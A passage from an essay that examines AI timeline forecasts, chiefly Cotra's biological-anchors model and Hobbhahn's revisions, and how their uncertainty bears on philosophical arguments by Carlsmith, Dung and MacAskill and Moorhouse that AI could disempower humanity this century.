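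A philosopher who uses Cotra's date for a more dangerous kind of AI assumes that the date still applies. A footnote in Epoch AI's summary suggests that she would probably have used the same anchors if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently. Small differences in definition may therefore not matter much, but the anchors also can't be used to estimate how much more compute a more dangerous system would need. If it needs a thousand times more, the date would be seven or eight years later at the rates in Cotra's model, which is tolerable for an argument about 2100. If it needs something that compute can't supply, such as goals of its own, adding a few years to the date won't correct the mistake.

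AI could also become dangerous before it becomes transformative. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn expects a gap of perhaps 5 to 15 years. But his example of severe harm is more than $100 billion in damage. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires ten times as much, and permanent disempowerment would be far worse. So Hobbhahn's estimate doesn't show that AI able to disempower humanity will arrive before transformative AI.

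MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires AI that can replace human researchers. They avoid Cotra's definition, but they have to infer AI's research ability from tests that leave out much of what researchers do.

Finally, someone has to build the system. MacAskill and Moorhouse make their forecast for a "default path" on which people don't agree to slow down. Dung defends this assumption by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have partly restricted. He thinks AI would be harder to restrict, because nuclear weapons require large, visible projects, contribute little to economic growth, and are obviously dangerous. Hobbhahn also guesses that up to four years would pass between the training run becoming affordable and the model affecting the economy, including the time needed to engineer and train it. That delay matters much more if the deadline is 2030 than if it is 2100.

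### What does "50 percent by 2050" mean?

MacAskill pointed out that Cotra's estimate of a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2050 holds only if the single values she chose for inputs, such as the weight of each anchor and the rate at which chips get cheaper, are right. Her aggressive settings move the 50 percent date to 2040, and her cautious ones move it to 2090.

She entered a range for the compute that each anchor requires, but not for chip prices. Hobbhahn thinks this makes the model overconfident. He says the model should treat the rates of progress in chips and methods as distributions that change over time.

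To get a probability that doesn't depend on one group of settings, a reader has to say how likely each group is and take an average. Suppose Cotra's best guess has a 50 percent chance of being right, and her aggressive and cautious settings have 25 percent each. Using the middle of each range that MacAskill reports, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is

0.25 × 40 + 0.5 × 14.5 + 0.25 × 3 = 18 percent.

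This is higher than the best guess alone, because the aggressive settings raise the average by more than the cautious settings lower it.

Hobbhahn kept the structure of Cotra's model and changed the inputs he disagreed with:

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
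| Model's computation compared with the brain's | 10 times | About one-third | One-tenth |
| Weight of the short-horizon anchor | 20 percent | 24 percent | 40 percent |
| Combined weight of genome and evolution anchors | 20 percent | 4 percent | 4 percent |
| Year when the chance reaches 50 percent | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Year when the chance reaches 75 percent | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

When the Forecasting Research Institute entered superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and methods, the model's median date moved to about 2090. The same model can therefore give well-informed people median dates almost sixty years apart. A philosopher who cites it should say whose inputs produced the date and why those inputs are better than the alternatives.

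Hobbhahn's inputs show how hard this is. In 2022 he expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra did, but he later withdrew that forecast because he had measured chips using a number format that AI developers had largely abandoned. In a later comment he gave substantial probability to AI being able to automate most jobs before 2026, which didn't happen.

Cotra let readers change her inputs and see how the forecast changed. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, the model still gave less than a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect. A more formal test that varied each input across its plausible range might have shown how much the forecast depended on the rate of progress in methods.

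### Multiplying the assumptions

Even if each assumption is likely, all seven together may not be. The probabilities below are made up to show how this works. Each is the chance that the assumption holds if the ones above it do:

| Assumption | For a 2040 deadline | For a 2100 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues for long enough | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| Compute is the main bottleneck | 70 percent | 90 percent |
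| Requirement is within range | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| Training can find the system | 80 percent | 85 percent |
| Data and environments suffice | 70 percent | 90 percent |
| It is the right kind of AI | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| Developers build it | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| All seven | 10 percent | 40 percent |

For 2100, no single assumption falls below 80 percent, yet the chance that they all hold is less than even.

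This method can also mislead in the other direction, because the assumptions aren't independent. If AI earns enough to pay for ever larger training runs, developers have probably found useful data as well, so the probability for data should be higher once we assume that growth. If we treat the assumptions as independent, we can make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

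The product also covers only one route to powerful AI. Karnofsky lists several others. Programmers might write part of the system by hand, researchers might find a far more efficient way to train it, or companies might combine many specialized systems without ever paying for one enormous training run. Dung makes the same point when he says that another breakthrough could succeed if scaling fails. To include these routes, calculate

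P(AI by the deadline) = P(scaling route) + P(scaling route fails) × P(another route works, if scaling fails).

If the chance of another route is 30 percent by 2100, the total rises from 40 to 58 percent (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30). If the chance is 5 percent by 2040, the total by that date rises only from 10 to about 15 percent. Other routes add more over the longer period because there is more time to find them.

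The 30 percent figure has to take into account why scaling failed. If the problem was a shortage of data, a more efficient method might get around it. But if a nuclear war destroyed the chip industry or governments banned advanced AI, most other routes would probably fail too.

Dung says that readers can multiply the probabilities of his premises to get a minimum probability for his conclusion. The 58 percent would cover his first two premises, that people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity and that they will do so. Someone who had given both premises a joint probability of 90 percent would have to lower the final figure by about a third. The argument would still describe a serious risk, but it would no longer support the unqualified claim that disempowerment will happen.

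### Does uncertainty make AI earlier or later?

Astral Codex Ten rightly points out that an unreliable forecast can be wrong in either direction. It uses the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the common mistake of taking doubts about a forecast as a reason to expect nothing unusual for a long time. But the effect of uncertainty also depends on the deadline.

Suppose AGI requires effective compute to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, and a forecaster thinks it will grow by either 0.4 or 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, with equal probability. If she uses only the average, 0.6, she predicts AGI in 20 years. If she keeps both possibilities, she predicts it in either 15 or 30 years. The average wait is then longer, at 22.5 years, but the chance of AGI within 15 years rises from zero to 50 percent, and the chance within 25 years falls from 100 percent to 50.

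More uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive tends to raise the probability that it arrives by dates well before the median, and lower the probability that it arrives by dates well after. If Hobbhahn is right that Cotra's model is overconfident, it probably gives too low a chance for 2036 and too high a chance for 2100. Correcting this would strengthen the case that AI *might* arrive soon, but weaken arguments like Dung's that it *will* arrive by a distant date.

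An argument with a distant deadline still needs a much less precise forecast. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, twenty years before Cotra's median date, the claim that it will arrive by 2100 is true. If it arrives in 2070, twenty years after her median, it is still thirty years ahead of Dung's deadline but only just meets Carlsmith's. Karnofsky adds that 2100 gives researchers more time than has passed since the invention of programmable computers. He says transformative AI by 2036 would require "a number of uncertain pieces to click into place".

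Cotra's forecast now looks too late, but this doesn't undermine the claim that powerful AI will arrive this century. Her largest known error was to expect slow progress in methods, and faster progress makes any deadline easier to meet. However, the same error shows that one badly chosen input can move the date by decades, so we should be less confident in any precise date, including the earlier one from a corrected model. The error is also weak evidence about how much compute AI needs. If AI needs far more than all the anchors suggest, even 2100 could be too early.

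MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, is more likely than not this century and "may well begin within a decade". Long-run growth in compute is useful evidence for the claim about this century even if the exact rates are wrong. The claim about the next decade depends on how quickly today's systems become able to do research, so a ten-year error in that estimate could make it false.

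Their practical advice doesn't require certainty about either date. Much of the preparation they recommend would waste little money or effort if the explosion never came, and by the time everyone was sure, it would be too late to prepare. Such precautions are therefore justified even if the probability is fairly low. A drastic measure, such as halting AI development for decades, would need stronger evidence about both the date and the danger.
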